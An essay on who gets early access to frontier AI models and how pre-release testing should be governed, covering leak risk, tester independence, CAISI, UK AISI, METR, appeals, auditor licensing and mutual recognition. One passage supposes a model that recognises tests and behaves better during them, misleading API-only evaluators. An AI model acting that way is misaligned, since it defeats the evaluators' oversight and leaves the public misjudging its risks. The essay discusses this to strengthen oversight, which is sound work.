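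On these numbers, adding one tester to a list of fifty customers raises the chance of a leak from 63.6% to 64.3%. If the new tester works independently of the existing one, the chance that both miss the flaw falls from 40% to 16%. A company or government that has already accepted fifty customers therefore gains very little security by turning away a second good tester, and leaves the flaw much more likely to be missed.

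A customer list therefore needs a different justification. The fiftieth customer is unlikely to find a flaw in the model, because it is using the model to repair its own software. Giving it access is worthwhile if those repairs protect enough people to outweigh the added risk of a leak. A company that maintains an operating system may easily meet that standard, but one that only wants a better coding assistant probably does not.

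The example treats all leaks as equal, but stolen weights are worse than a stolen customer password. A thief can keep the weights for good, whereas the password stops working once somebody closes the account. If three testers could each copy the weights and each had a 5% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 14%. This is a reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers, where testers can still examine them.

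Nobody has enough data to say whether 2% is realistic. An online group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so the chance is not negligible. METR (2026) calls the two attacks it disclosed in August "near-misses". In one, the attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

### How independent are the testers?

CAISI, UK AISI and METR are separate organizations, but they may miss some of the same problems. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. They want it to become the standard for public bodies, non-profits and companies, because new evaluators could then start work at much lower cost.

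Two teams can use the same program, such as Inspect, to run entirely different tests. But a fault in the program could affect everyone's results, and a small team is likely to start with tests that someone else has already written for Inspect. Evaluators can keep most of the savings and avoid much of the danger if they share the software but write some of their own tests and keep those private.

Giving all testers similar access may be a more serious weakness. If every tester works through an API, a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could mislead them all. A tester who can read the model's activations may catch what the others miss. In the example, giving one tester white-box access could help more than adding a third tester with API access.

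Some of the testers also pay others. UK AISI is among METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Neither arrangement gives METR a reason to please AI companies, and the income helps it refuse money from them. But a cut to the British government's research budget could weaken both UK AISI and METR.

### The argument for government control

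When a developer gives out access too freely, strangers bear most of the harm from a leak, so someone who answers to the public should have a say. The threat is also growing. British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He wanted developers to concentrate models in the hands of "good actors".

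Governments also have powers that no private tester has. In September Dario Amodei compared the evaluators he planned to bring into Anthropic with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its regulator. On this argument, only a government can stop a company that ignores a tester's warning.

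The Center for American Progress criticizes the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but concedes that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too.

These arguments justify a power to stop a dangerous release and to set security rules for everyone with access, but not to let officials choose users one by one under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly admit the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It adds that they could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article presents both scenarios as hypothetical.

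Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of testing. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public should be able to learn from a review whether a developer's safety claims are sound. If a hospital uses a model that later causes harm, it should be able to tell whether the hospital made a mistake or the reviewers missed a flaw in the model. Londoño also asks whether a company could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had cleared its model. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks or see which organisations helped shape the framework.

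The benefit of restricting access is also temporary. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A lead of several months still helps defenders, but a slow approval process now uses up a larger share of it.

### The argument for several testers

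Having several testers protects against political and commercial pressure as well as technical mistakes, because testers under different pressures are less likely to keep quiet about the same fault. METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, so it has a reason not to offend them. CAISI depends on the administration, which chooses its director and can tell it to stop publishing. CAISI might therefore find it easier than METR to publish a fault that embarrasses a company, while METR might find it easier to publish a fault in a model that the White House has praised.

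A second tester is also useful when the first loses access. UK AISI had no early access to Mythos 5.1, but METR tested the model before its launch. METR's test was much better than no outside evaluation, but it did not fully replace one by UK AISI, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and did not run the institute's simulated attacks.

Gyges gives the most forceful reply. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would usually have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job, and that presenting it as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

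The criticism of METR's ties and size is fair, but the conclusion drawn from it goes too far. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including its view that the company's risk report did not adequately support its main conclusion. METR also does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A tester without legal authority can still warn the public if the company cannot suppress the warning.

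That condition is in doubt. Anthropic can require METR's embedded staff to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. At the November hearing, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are necessary, but if the company edits every tester's report, having several testers could give the public a false sense of security, because each would appear to have checked the company independently.

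Governments are also subject to commercial influence. The British government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from UK AISI, but ministers who rely on the companies for one project may be slower to criticise them over another.

### Published criteria

The administration could publish its criteria without waiting for Congress. Londoño would keep secret only the details that could help attackers and sees no reason to hide the definition of a "covered model", the meaning of "state of the art" or the general criteria for judging a model. If these were public, a company could tell in advance whether the process applied to it, and outside researchers could question the criteria.

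Publishing the criteria would help less if they were too vague to apply. The August framework reportedly leaves its main terms unclear, so officials would need to clarify the framework as well as publish it. They could still apply clear criteria unfairly. If officials turned down a bank that met every published condition, the bank would have much better grounds for complaint, but it would also need someone to hear it.

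### Deadlines and appeals

The June order does not limit how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does. A 14-day limit would not have affected GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released after 13 days, but it would have ended the export order four days sooner and the dispute over Project Glasswing by mid-May.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. Treating silence as refusal would let officials reject a request by ignoring it, while treating silence as permission could let a dangerous model through because an overworked office ran out of time. Officials could have one short extension if they gave the company written reasons. CAISI would also need enough staff to meet the deadline, so this remedy depends partly on its budget.

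The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses. Covering every restriction matters because most of the American measures in the table cited no legal authority. A law that covered only formal orders would give officials another reason to rely on private requests.

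Courts would rarely decide in time to help a tester before release. Even a ruling within a month would have come too late for every restriction on a particular model in 2026 except the April objection. A faster appeal could go to an official who had no part in the original decision and had to answer in writing within a few days. Courts could then deal with longer restrictions, or with an agency that kept repeating the same mistake. An override by Congress would be slower still and would probably suit only major, lasting restrictions.

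### A law for CAISI

A bill to give CAISI a basis in law passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said this was too little money. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Transformer adds that House rules limited such a bill to $20 million at the time.

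Even the smaller sum would double CAISI's regular funding, if Congress then provided the money. Transformer argues that a law would also help protect CAISI from political influence and from closure by a hostile administration. How much it helped would depend on the details, since a law could list CAISI's duties and still leave the White House free to replace its director or hold back its reports. The law would address the problems of 2026 more directly if it gave the director a fixed term and required a summary of each test to be published after the model's release.

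CAISI's place in the government also matters. The House bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Energy Department has secure facilities, powerful computers and nuclear expertise. The Pentagon has much of the relevant military knowledge, but it would be a poor choice to oversee testing of Anthropic's models while the two are in court.

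### Places for independent evaluators

A law or agreement could reserve two or three places in each round of early testing for independent evaluators. The hypothetical calculation supports a small number, chosen for their different methods. A developer choosing alone could pick the friendliest evaluators, and officials choosing alone could exclude their critics. One solution is for a public body to approve a pool of qualified evaluators under published standards, with places then assigned by rotation or by lot.

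A draft American bill comes close to this. Transformer reports that the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The full bill had almost no chance of passing that Congress because most Democrats objected to how it would override state AI laws. Lawmakers could still revive the auditor section separately.

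Licensing would give evaluators a legal role that a developer could not take away on its own. It would also give CAISI power over its potential rivals. An evaluator that had criticised CAISI would have to ask it for a licence, so the bill would need to set clear grounds for refusal and allow appeals to an outside body.

The British government also supports the principle. One of the four principles Burnham announced in November is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. He described the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain's G20 presidency, so they do not yet bind any company.

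Reserving a place for a second evaluator would help little unless that evaluator had time to test and freedom to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in October that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. With repeatable tests, a second evaluator could check the first one's findings even if it joined later or had less access.

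### Mutual recognition between institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up institutes like UK AISI, often with British help. If each one tested every frontier model before release, developers would face a long series of similar tests, and the chance of a leak would grow. The institutes could avoid this by recognising one another's work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a more ambitious version. Several bodies, mainly government institutes, would test a model, and a national regulator would then decide whether the developer could release it. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would align and monitor the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, but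 it would also create a strong incentive to influence the agency's decisions. The proposal assumed a level of cooperation among the United States and its allies that is harder to expect after the dispute over British testers.

Under a simpler agreement, the institutes could accept one another's results, so Japan, for example, would not repeat a test that Britain had already done. Smaller countries would save money and learn about models they could never test themselves. But if every country relied on the same British test, they would all miss any flaw that it missed. In the hypothetical example, ten countries that accept one tester's verdict still have a 40% chance of missing the flaw.

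The institutes would lose less by recognising one another's security checks. If Britain and the United States agreed on how to vet staff and protect a model, a team approved in one country could start work without a second approval in the other. Each institute would still run its own tests and reach its own conclusions. The agreement would also address the fear of leaks more directly than the September request did, because American officials could specify the security standard British testers had to meet. Chatham House reports that in June G7 governments discussed a trusted-partner scheme for access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme could cover testers' access, but only for the countries it admitted.
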